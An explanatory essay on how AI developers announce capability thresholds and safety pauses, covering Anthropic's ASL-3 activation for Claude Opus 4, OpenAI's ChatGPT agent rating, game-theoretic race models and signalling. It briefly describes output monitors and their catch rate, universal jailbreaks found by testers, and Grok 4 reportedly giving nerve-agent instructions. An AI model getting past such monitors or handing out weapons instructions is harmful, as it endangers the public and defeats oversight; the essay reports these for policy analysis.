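# Announcing AI capability thresholds and safety pauses without speeding up the race

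## Thresholds, pauses and races: what is announced, and to whom

Frontier developers are the few companies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. By the middle of 2024, three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had published policies that tie their safeguards to what a model can do. For instance, if a model becomes able to guide an amateur through building a biological weapon, the company promises to protect it more heavily or hold it back. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability, set by the company in advance, that triggers these measures.

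A safety pause is a temporary stop, for safety reasons, to training a model, using it inside the company, or releasing it. Stopping training means giving up progress, whereas a developer that postpones a release loses some revenue but can keep using the finished model in its own research and keep training the next one. OpenAI has done both. In July 2025 it postponed the release of an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) to do more safety tests, according to the Transformer newsletter's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. In August 2026 it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A milder option is pacing, which means slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up, without stopping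 it. OpenAI uses the term in the title of its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to go faster, or to spend less on safety, because it expects its rivals to do so. Rivals, investors, regulators and foreign governments all read announcements about thresholds and pauses, and their conclusions can raise or lower that pressure.

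### From test result to safeguard

In a 2024 primer the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described threshold policies as "if-then commitments". If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are.

The hard part is finding out whether the "if" holds. The ideal experiment, which nobody is going to run, would give determined people with no expertise some basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group working without the model. A safer version swaps the weapon for harmless tasks of similar difficulty, but it takes a lot of money and time. Most evaluations, as the field calls these tests, are therefore sets of questions, which are easier than the real task. A model that fails them probably cannot help someone make and release a weapon, but a model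 that passes may or may not be able to. For this reason, some developers leave a buffer and act when the results suggest that the capability is near.

People then have to decide what the results mean. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group considers both the scores and how sound the tests were. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

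OpenAI's April 2025 policy tied its commitments to a model's capability level. It rated a model "High" if the model significantly increased the risk from an existing route to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI promised adequate safeguards before releasing such a model and, where the danger lay in hacking, before using it on a large scale inside the company. A model was "Critical" if it opened an unprecedented new route to such harm. OpenAI promised to halt further development of these models until it had worked out what adequate safeguards would be. The policy could therefore lead to a pause in release, internal use or training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the policy by August 2026.

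Crossing a threshold does not in itself mean stopping. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) separates capability thresholds, which it defines by a model's capabilities together with adequate safeguards, from red lines, which are capabilities that no safeguard makes acceptable. The two announcements that best show how the system works in practice, both from 2025, concerned capability thresholds, and both models were released to customers with new protections.

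### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that the model would run under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards it had not applied to any earlier model. A model reaches the relevant threshold once it can significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

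Anthropic's policy puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the lighter safeguards. According to its announcement page, the company must apply the higher standard if a model reaches the threshold or if it has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been far enough below, but Anthropic "could not rule out" that its successor, Claude Opus 4, needed ASL-3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 scored clearly better than its predecessor on some stand-in tasks for weapons work, including virus acquisition, and that some outside testers said it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less, under the old ASL-2 standard, according to the system card (the technical and safety report) for the two models.

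Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, and it reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that the model did not need them. It also withheld the specific attack scenarios it was guarding against, to avoid encouraging anyone to try them.

Anthropic began using separate language models to read what users typed and what Claude answered, and to block a narrow band of weapons-related material, at first only biological. It offered rewards for "universal jailbreaks", prompting tricks that reliably defeat the protections, and gave vetted organisations exemptions for legitimate work. It also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model without safeguards. Staff who wanted access to the weights needed a second person's approval, and the company began to limit how fast data could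 leave the systems that held them. Anthropic designed these measures to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not state attackers that target the company specifically.

OpenAI made its own announcement on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web, runs code and completes tasks for users. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the launch as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. A model meets that threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met this definition and was taking "a precautionary approach".

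The test results were mixed. On ten very hard biology questions that require searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, it did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human score of 40 percent. It was better than earlier models at spotting errors in laboratory protocols but worse than the median expert. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version that does not refuse requests. They found that it offered substantial help to people with laboratory experience, but also that it made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

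OpenAI also gave people from non-biological sciences two quizzes on making dangerous agents, one with ordinary web search and one with the product. With the product, the average score was higher on one topic (50.5 percent, against 44.7 with web search) and slightly lower on the other (36.9 against 37.8). OpenAI had sized the experiment to detect a large effect and did not find one, but a smaller effect is possible. The participants also used a pre-release version of the product, not the model without safeguards, so the results are better evidence about the safeguards than about the raw capability that the threshold concerns.

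OpenAI's argument for the "High" classification was cumulative. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and each step since had looked minor, but a series of minor steps can together take a model past the threshold even if no single step visibly does. The argument is reasonable, and it makes the date of the crossing partly a matter of choice.

OpenAI accompanied the rating with a two-stage monitor on all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier picked out anything about biology, and a slower reasoning model judged whether the user could safely see it. On a deliberately difficult test set, the second stage caught about 84 percent of the dangerous material. OpenAI also banned users who sought help with weapons. Before the launch, it fixed the vulnerabilities behind seven universal attacks found by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Outsiders could check less about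 how OpenAI protected the model's weights. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review on the website AI Safety Claims Analysis, complained that OpenAI had not stated whether it met its own "High" security standard, and that outsiders could not refute such a claim if it were made.

### What "cannot rule out" means

An evaluation can show that a model is below a threshold, show that it is above, or be inconclusive. Both companies reported inconclusive results and applied the safeguards meant for a model above the threshold. "Cannot rule out" therefore means that a company can no longer show the model is safe, not that anyone has shown it is dangerous. The phrase also gives no probability, so a company that put the chance at five percent and one that put it at eighty could both use it honestly.

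"Cannot rule out" is partly a statement about the tests. Once a model passes the easy ones, only slow and expensive studies can settle the question, and Anthropic acknowledged that reaching a verdict takes longer as models approach a threshold. As one would expect, the wording has recurred. OpenAI repeated its July statement almost word for word for GPT-5, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied "cannot rule out" to the far more serious Critical level.

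Precaution can also be convenient, because a developer with safeguards ready can release a model now and finish assessing it later. Anthropic gave other reasons. It wanted the protections working before it needed them, and it wanted practice in improving them. It could have had all of these motives at once. Its announcement was less clear about whether its policy had required the step or the company had chosen it. Anthropic wrote that the policy requires the higher standard when the company has not settled the question, but also that it had acted "proactively", as the policy allows. The difference matters because a company reveals less about its intentions by following a rule than by going beyond it.

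### Who is listening

Rival developers are the most expert readers of a threshold announcement. They mainly learn a competitor's position, meaning how capable its models are, rather than its method, which would help them build the same thing. Information about position can be quite precise. A rival with access to the same ten biology questions could see where it stood against ChatGPT agent. It could also see that the gains came on tasks that reward searching and combining many sources, which is a hint about method. Google went further and gave a forecast, which for a competitor is close to a schedule. When it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, it added that revisions "in the next few months" might reach the full threshold, as Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*.

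The public mostly learns about these documents from headlines. Fortune's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) presented the ability as a fact in its headline, but the article quoted an OpenAI safety researcher on the lack of definitive evidence. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) has a similar headline. OpenAI's staff differed in emphasis. Boaz Barak, a member of its technical staff, posted that "the risk is very real" while conceding that the company could not be sure about this model. Biosecurity specialists saw the rating differently. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, presents a "High" rating without definitive evidence as an example for the industry.

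An investor can find both good and bad news in Anthropic's ASL-3 report. Anthropic launched Opus 4 as "the world's best coding model", and the report is further evidence of a jump in ability. It also lists drawbacks: extra computing for the monitors, legitimate requests blocked by mistake, 5.2 percent of staff in security and related roles, and the chance that a later threshold will delay a product.

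Regulators learn from an announcement that a company considers the danger close enough to act on. Newman and colleagues call the new safeguards "an implicit admission that the risks are real". They also object that Google alone decided where to set its threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024. Most of those who answered the question agreed that companies should disclose a breach publicly and inform key stakeholders, but they did not agree on what else a company should do. Some officials do not have to wait for an announcement, since OpenAI gave the UK institute and its American counterpart early access to ChatGPT agent.

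A foreign government can read the announcement as a report on another country's lead. From the security section of Anthropic's announcement, it would also learn that the company considers its model weights worth protecting with a hundred new controls, and that it did not design those controls to stop a determined state.

These readings differ because the dangerous ability and the valuable one are largely the same. A model that could help a novice build a weapon could also help a laboratory develop a vaccine, and a model that finds software flaws for attackers can find them for defenders. When a developer writes that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, the public may see a careful company, while a competitor may see proof that a valuable capability is within reach and that somebody else is about to get it. No wording can fully prevent the second reading, because the caution only makes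 sense if the model may have the capability.

### The collective action problem

Suppose two developers each believe their next model needs three more months of safety work, and each would accept the delay if the other did. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other, which releases the dangerous capability on the original date anyway. So both go ahead. This is a collective action problem, in which each developer acts sensibly given what it expects of the other, but both end up worse off than if they had agreed to wait.

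OpenAI's framework includes a version of this reasoning. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, on the grounds that the rival has already raised the risk to everyone. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and, to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its requirements, but that limit depends in part on the safeguards of its least careful competitor.

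Some competitors publish little about the safety of their models. Transformer reported that Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 with no safety information the week before ChatGPT agent appeared. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but had not published the results. Publishing a risk rating exposes a developer to unwelcome headlines that a silent competitor avoids, at least until outsiders test the competitor's model. Outsiders who tested Grok 4 soon found that it would give detailed instructions for making nerve agents.

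The Carnegie Endowment primer describes a more hopeful possibility, a "race to the top", in which developers may build and release powerful models only with strong safeguards and so compete to produce them. That depends on each developer expecting the others to be bound too, and announcements are among the few things it can base that expectation on. A developer has a reason to hurry if it takes a rival's "cannot rule out" to mean that the rival is months ahead. That reason is somewhat weaker if it thinks the rival will accept significant costs and delays before going further.

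## What models and one experiment say about disclosure and restraint

Rivals learn more from a threshold announcement about a developer's position than about its methods. An early model of AI competition suggested that knowing each other's positions may not calm a race, even though a company that knows where it stands does not have to assume the worst.

### Knowing where a rival stands

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1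 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

The paper then varies what the teams know and looks for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give a zero risk of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if all capabilities are public.

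When capabilities are private, a strong team plays safe because it will probably win anyway, and only a weak team gambles. A weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too, which becomes unlikely as µ grows. When capabilities are public, the leader's equilibrium safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster, however capable the two teams are. Making capabilities public can therefore create danger between two very capable, closely matched teams that would otherwise have been fairly safe.

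The paper's abstract overstates this result by presenting more knowledge as always more dangerous. Whether public information is riskier than private information depends on the inputs. Halving both numbers, to e = 0.5 and µ = 1, leaves the risk with public information at 42 percent but raises the risk with private information to 56 percent. Capabilities are now low for all teams, so teams that know only their own are more inclined to take risks, whereas a team that can see a comfortable gap has no reason to. Only complete ignorance, in which teams don't know even their own capabilities, is safer in every case, and that isn't possible for a company that tests its own models.

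*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this set-up but replaces the teams with two states and adds luck. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. In the newer model, a state with score k₁ beats a state with score k₂ with probability e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where e is the mathematical constant and m is called decisiveness. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning, and as m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one. A state that leads by 0.5, half the distance between no safety and complete safety, wins 62 percent of the time if m = 1 and 95 percent if m = 6.

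Whether disclosure raises or lowers risk depends partly on how much luck affects the race. States that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut corners if they find they are close. If luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains them little even in a close race, so the second effect fades. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information about capabilities raises the risk only when m is above about 6, and lowers it below that.

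Nobody has measured m for frontier AI. The authors expect it to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, because the link between effort and result is then clear, and low when researchers are still searching a wide space of ideas. Frontier language models are arguably nearer the high end, since each generation builds heavily on the last. But a company that loses one round can release a better model a few months later, which makes each round less decisive.

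The article also fits four historical cases to the model, two of which involved public claims or demonstrations. In October 1957 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would conclude it was too far behind to compete. He did not back up the claim, but the US Air Force already overestimated the Soviet programme, and the Americans built faster. By the time they learned of their mistake in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Also in October 1957, the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. This was a real demonstration by a rival that turned out to be close, and the United States put up its own satellite within four months. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and set off no race. The remaining case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which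 most states that know they are far behind do not try to catch up.

The authors already had the model when they chose one case for each combination of gap and information, so the cases illustrate the argument but don't test it. The missile race also fits poorly. The authors classify it as a race with private information, even though it included one of the most prominent announcements of the Cold War, because nobody could check what Khrushchev said. They therefore count an unverified boast as no disclosure, which leaves open what makes an announcement believable.

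In an extension, the loser of the race can also cause a disaster. Both sides then take less care, because each side's precautions partly benefit the other. This version is closer to AI development, where the company in second place usually releases its model too.

### Two firms that can watch each other

In both models, the competitors choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other. Real developers can see a rival speed up and respond, and the prospect of that response may be enough to keep the rival from speeding up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without a government forcing them.

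At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. The safety threshold is the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed g, which is more than 0 and less than 1, so firms that race will eventually exceed it. This threshold differs from the capability thresholds in company policies because no company sets it and it keeps moving.

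There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the safety threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. It continues during a pause until the threshold catches up with the frontier, because the models that already exist remain dangerous until then.

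Before any disaster, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Both firms discount future profits at rate r.

The simplest version has a constant hazard h whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level, exactly on the threshold, with profits of 1. If both pace, moving at speed g, profits grow at g(α−β) with no risk, so the stream of profits is worth 1/(r − g(α−β)). If both race, profits grow at the full α−β, but the firms face a hazard h of losing everything, so the stream is worth 1/(r − (α−β) + h).

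As an invented example, let r = 0.15, α−β = 0.10 and g = 0.5. Pacing is then worth 10. Racing is worth 14.3 if h = 0.02 but 6.7 if h = 0.10. The two are equal at h = 0.05.

This compares two futures in which the firms behave identically, so it does not yet give the equilibrium condition. Each firm controls only its own speed, so it might do better by racing while the other paces, or it might see no point in slowing down if its rival won't.

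The equilibrium condition follows from the cost of slowing down. A firm that drops from speed 1 to speed g for one unit of time gives up 1−g of capability, which lowers its profits by roughly α(1−g), and it avoids a hazard of h. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only when h is above (1−g)α. If the rival slows down too, the firm recovers part of the loss because a less capable rival takes fewer of its customers, so the cost falls to (1−g)(α−β).

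Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two values divide the possibilities into three regions:

- If h is below (1−g)(α−β), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot keep pacing from a level start on the threshold. Either could guarantee itself at least the racing payoff by breaking away.
- If h lies between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If h is above (1−g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, since a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races.

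The lower boundary is the same 0.05 at which the two joint payoffs were equal. So when firms can observe each other immediately, pacing can be an equilibrium exactly when it gives both of them at least as high a payoff as racing. One way to sustain it is for each firm to pace as long as the other does, and to race forever once either has raced. We can't tell from the joint payoffs alone whether the firms will end up pacing, because racing also remains an equilibrium until h passes the upper boundary.

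In the middle region, both firms would prefer the pacing outcome, but each will still race if it expects the other to. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that paces until its rival catches up and then has to race earns only about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout, but that is enough to make it race. A public commitment to slow down could do the most good in this middle region, by changing what each firm expects of the other. In the lowest region, a firm would have a reason to break the commitment as soon as it had made it.

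An announcement could also change what the firms believe about the hazard, h. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know h, but real developers disagree widely about it. A credible finding that a model has passed a dangerous threshold might persuade a sceptical rival that the hazard is higher than it thought, which would move the rival towards the regions where pacing is possible. But the finding would also reveal the developer's position, so it could make pacing either more or less likely.

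Faster safety research lowers both boundaries in the constant-hazard case, because pacing then means giving up less speed. If capability starts far above the safety threshold, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and expose the firms to too much danger.

### Deployment lag

In the setup so far, each firm sees the other's true capability at every moment. In practice, companies use their newest models internally before outsiders can observe them. The deployment lag is the time from when a company has a model to when outsiders can observe it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L, so each firm knows its own current capability but only what its rival's capability was a time L ago.

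A firm that secretly speeds up now builds a lead of (1−g)L before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival responds by racing. The longer the lag, the larger the lead and the more tempting it is to cheat. Pacing fails at any lag in the lowest region, survives in the middle region only if the lag is no longer than some maximum, L*, and survives at any lag in the highest.

Finding L* for the example above requires one more number, because α and β now matter separately. With α = 0.30 and β = 0.20, the paper's formulas give the values below. If the rates are per year, the lags are in years.

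| Hazard h | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibria with no lag | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | racing only | none |
| 0.06 | 10 | 9.1 | racing and pacing | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 | racing and pacing | 5.8 |
| 0.16 | 10 | 4.8 | pacing only | any |

When the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile, even a short lag undoes it. At h = 0.10, the firms can tolerate much more secrecy, because a firm that cheats has more to fear from the race it would start. Every number in the table comes from invented inputs, so the table doesn't show which lags would be safe for real companies. With any lag, joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every level of hazard, under the weaker definition of equilibrium the paper uses for this part.

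They conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment. Their example is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor such as the research organisation METR, with nearly the same access as a company's employees. If the evaluator reports what it sees, the lag shrinks or disappears.

This part of the model assumes that profits and danger both begin only at deployment, so an AI system that a company keeps to itself is harmless. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before large-scale internal use of some systems, which implies that they can be dangerous even when used only internally. If they can, a long lag adds a risk that the calculation omits.

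### One lab's restraint and a common rule

Fudenberg and Koh's firms restrain each other because each can punish the other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) models three labs that cannot punish each other. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, and keeps to that share throughout. A faster lab is more likely to win a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three.

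Gan models the three labs during what he calls the takeoff period, which runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, each spends 50 percent of its computing power on capability research, and takeoff lasts 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that set the same share for all three to maximise their combined payoff would cut that share to 0.06 percent. Takeoff would then last 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

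The size of the difference comes from how each lab weighs a delay. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by more than the discount rate r, which is 0.25 percent a month. For one of N racing labs, the reduction must exceed Nr + κ(N−1)π, where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the required reduction is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or 8.25 percent, about 33 times as high as under the common rule. The first term is three times the discount rate because each lab cares about only its own third of the hazard, and the second comes from competition for the prize.

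The figures of 18 and 69 months rest on assumptions and should not be read as a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose figures are judgments. He assumed that racing labs use half of their computing power for research and adjusted κ to produce that share. The model's output of 69 months depends on all of these choices and on a rule so strict that it nearly stops capability research. Progress continues under that rule only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If the common rule could delay the end of takeoff by a year at most, the period would last 30 months and the risk would be 47 percent. If the starting risk were 25 percent, the unrestricted rule would cut it to 3.8 percent. If full-speed takeoff took less than about 13 months, no value of κ would make the labs choose the 50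 percent share.

Gan also considers the case where only one lab adopts the strict 0.06 percent share. Its two rivals slow down from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Most of this drop follows from the assumption that each lab carries a third of the industry's hazard, since the same formula would give a risk of about 61 percent even if the rivals had not reacted. If the prize were smaller, the rivals would respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up.

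This is less bleak for a company deciding whether to pause alone than the usual argument that a rival will take its place. Reducing the chance of catastrophe by 18 points would be very valuable, if the estimate were right. But the lab that pauses bears most of the commercial cost, and at least two-thirds of the original danger remains.

A voluntary promise by all three labs to keep to the common share would not last in this model, since each would gain by speeding up again. (For a similar reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.) Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about promises, largely because the firms in their model can respond when another firm breaks its promise. Gan's labs each choose one share for the whole period, so they cannot respond if a rival cheats. How well a real promise would hold depends on how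 quickly the other companies could find out about a breach and how much they could do about it.

Gan's result on openness concerns disclosure of method, which means publishing findings that help others reach the same capability. If every lab publishes all of its capability findings immediately, the labs share a single frontier, and extra research moves all of them forward equally. Research then no longer improves any lab's chance of winning the prize. It also raises the shared hazard in the same proportion as it brings forward the shared arrival date, so each lab gives danger and benefit the same relative weight they have under the common rule. The labs therefore slow to the coordinated pace without any limit on their research.

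Real publication would fall well short of this. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, which brings back part of the contest. Labs can also keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Gan acknowledges all three problems. His model also defines catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, while many capability thresholds concern misuse. If a developer's AI model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, publishing how to make such a model would put it within reach of many more people, and Gan does not include that risk in his calculation.

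### What people did in a laboratory race

Formal models assume that competitors calculate their best response. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to each play the role of a company developing a technology against one competitor. In every round, both companies chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps.

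Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. An unsafe choice earned 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe choice earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending the game. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, which was split in a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

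The researchers had registered their two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People in the 60 and 90 percent groups chose unsafe development about equally often, and a separate test of willingness to take risks did not predict people's choices. The researchers then ran an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onwards, which produced their headline findings.

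Participants responded most clearly to the rival's conduct. When a participant was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). If that participant would otherwise have chosen unsafe development half the time, the probability of an unsafe choice would rise to about 65 percent.

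People who were behind also took more risks, though the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 34 percent higher for each step a participant was behind (a coefficient of −0.296 for each step ahead, p = 0.048). That is equivalent to going from a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to about 57 percent. The effect is smaller and not statistically significant when the analysis leaves out participants' first-round choices (−0.238, p = 0.113). After a participant had played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead more inclined to take another risk.

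These figures don't establish cause, as Fernández Domingos and Han themselves caution. A player who is behind has usually played safe more often than the rival, so the same habits that shape the next choice also produce the gap. In the experiment, the danger fell only on the winner who had taken the risks, whereas a disaster in the formal models hurts everyone. Two unsafe players also earned twice as much per round as two safe ones, so the players had less reason to want mutual restraint than the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do.

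Every participant could see the rival's last move, position and accumulated risk. The researchers did not vary disclosure, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding that information would have made participants act more safely. Participants reacted more clearly to what a rival had just done than to how far ahead the rival was. This tentatively suggests that, if companies behave similarly, a report that a competitor has skipped its safety tests could do more damage than a report that it has a better model.

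The experiment is also some evidence against the idea that competitors give up when they learn they are behind. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect competitors to give up only when the gap is large. The experiment's analysis treats every additional step as having the same effect, so it would not detect people who stopped trying once they were far enough behind.

### Position, method and the speed of detection

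Armstrong and colleagues worry about teams learning each other's positions, while Gan finds that publishing everything, including methods, would slow the race. A team that learns its rival's position knows how large the gap is but still has to close it, and if the gap is small, it can do so by cutting corners. A lab that receives its rival's methods catches up without cutting corners, and if every new finding is also public, it cannot then pull ahead.

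Partial publication may be worse than either full publication or secrecy. If a leading lab publishes enough to bring its rivals close but withholds its latest findings, everyone knows the gap is small and there is still a prize for being ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found this situation the most dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rivalry between states, helping a weaker state catch up can also remove a restraint. If hostility between the two states is moderate, or the weaker one has little capability, the weaker one deploys a risky technology only once it has drawn level with the leader.

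The lag result concerns how quickly a firm notices that its rival has changed speed. A company could shorten this lag without publishing test scores by letting an outsider confirm that it is keeping to an agreed pace. A long safety report on the day of a release may reveal much about the company's position but do little to shorten the lag. Rivals learn how capable the company was when it finished that model, but by the time they read the report, it may have spent months training the next one. The system cards for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent were reports of this kind.

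Knowledge of position can also make an agreement easier to reach. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong's model a promise by firms to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. The promise takes effect only if all competitors sign it, and it makes losing less painful because some of the winner's profits go to causes the losers also value. With two firms, e = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.5. If the firms pledge half of the profits and regard money given to those causes as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, that level rises to 0.8.

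Bova and colleagues find that firms often accept a wider range of these pledges once they know each other's capabilities, and that the pledges are most attractive when the race is most dangerous. An announcement that reveals two companies to be nearly level could therefore raise the danger if nothing else happens, but also make a deal more likely. Armstrong's original model leaves out the second effect because the only decision in it is how much safety to give up.

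A leader can also trade its methods for a rival's restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, a model named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, the leader shares some of its discoveries in other areas with a rival that is behind, and the rival promises to stay out of one kind of technology that the leader considers dangerous. The leader shares these discoveries only with that rival and does not publish them. The pact holds without an outside enforcer as long as both sides gain more from keeping it than from breaking it.

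## When rivals and the public believe an announcement

A developer that announces a safety pause is claiming that its model is capable enough to be dangerous and that the developer is giving something up by waiting. Rivals have reason to doubt both claims, because a company that wanted a friendlier regulator, a reputation for responsibility or slower competitors would make the same announcement even if it were false. Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making it.

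### Why a cost can make a pause believable

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described a way around this problem. In his model, employers cannot see how able a job applicant is, and education does not make anyone more productive. But able people find education easier, so employers can still learn something about an applicant's ability from a degree. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, explains how in 1997 the political scientist James Fearon applied this reasoning to international crises. A government that really would go to war over a territory can show it by doing something that would make a bluffing government lose more than it gained. Such an act is called a costly signal.

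Suppose an AI lab gains 10 units of benefit from being believed, through goodwill from regulators and restraint from rivals. A careful lab loses 6 units by pausing, because it would have spent some of that time on safety work anyway. A careless lab loses 14, because it was counting on getting to market first. Pausing therefore leaves the careful lab 4 units better off and the careless lab 4 units worse off. Only the careful lab pauses, so anyone who sees a pause can tell that the lab is careful.

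Now suppose the training run was late anyway because some chips had not arrived. A careful lab and a careless lab would each lose only 3 by pausing and gain 7, so both announce a pause. An observer who thought the lab was equally likely to be careful or careless has no reason to change that view.

Outsiders often won't know whether a run was late. If our observer puts the chance that it was at one half, a pause should raise the estimated probability that the lab is careful from 50 to 67 percent. If the observer puts that chance at one in five, the pause should raise the estimate to 83 percent. A lab could therefore make its pause more convincing, without lengthening it, by proving that the run had been on schedule.

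A pause works as a signal only if being believed is worth more than the pause costs the careful lab and less than it costs the careless one. If investors took a pause as evidence of a very strong model and the share price rose, pausing might cost the careless lab less than being believed is worth, and the signal would fail.

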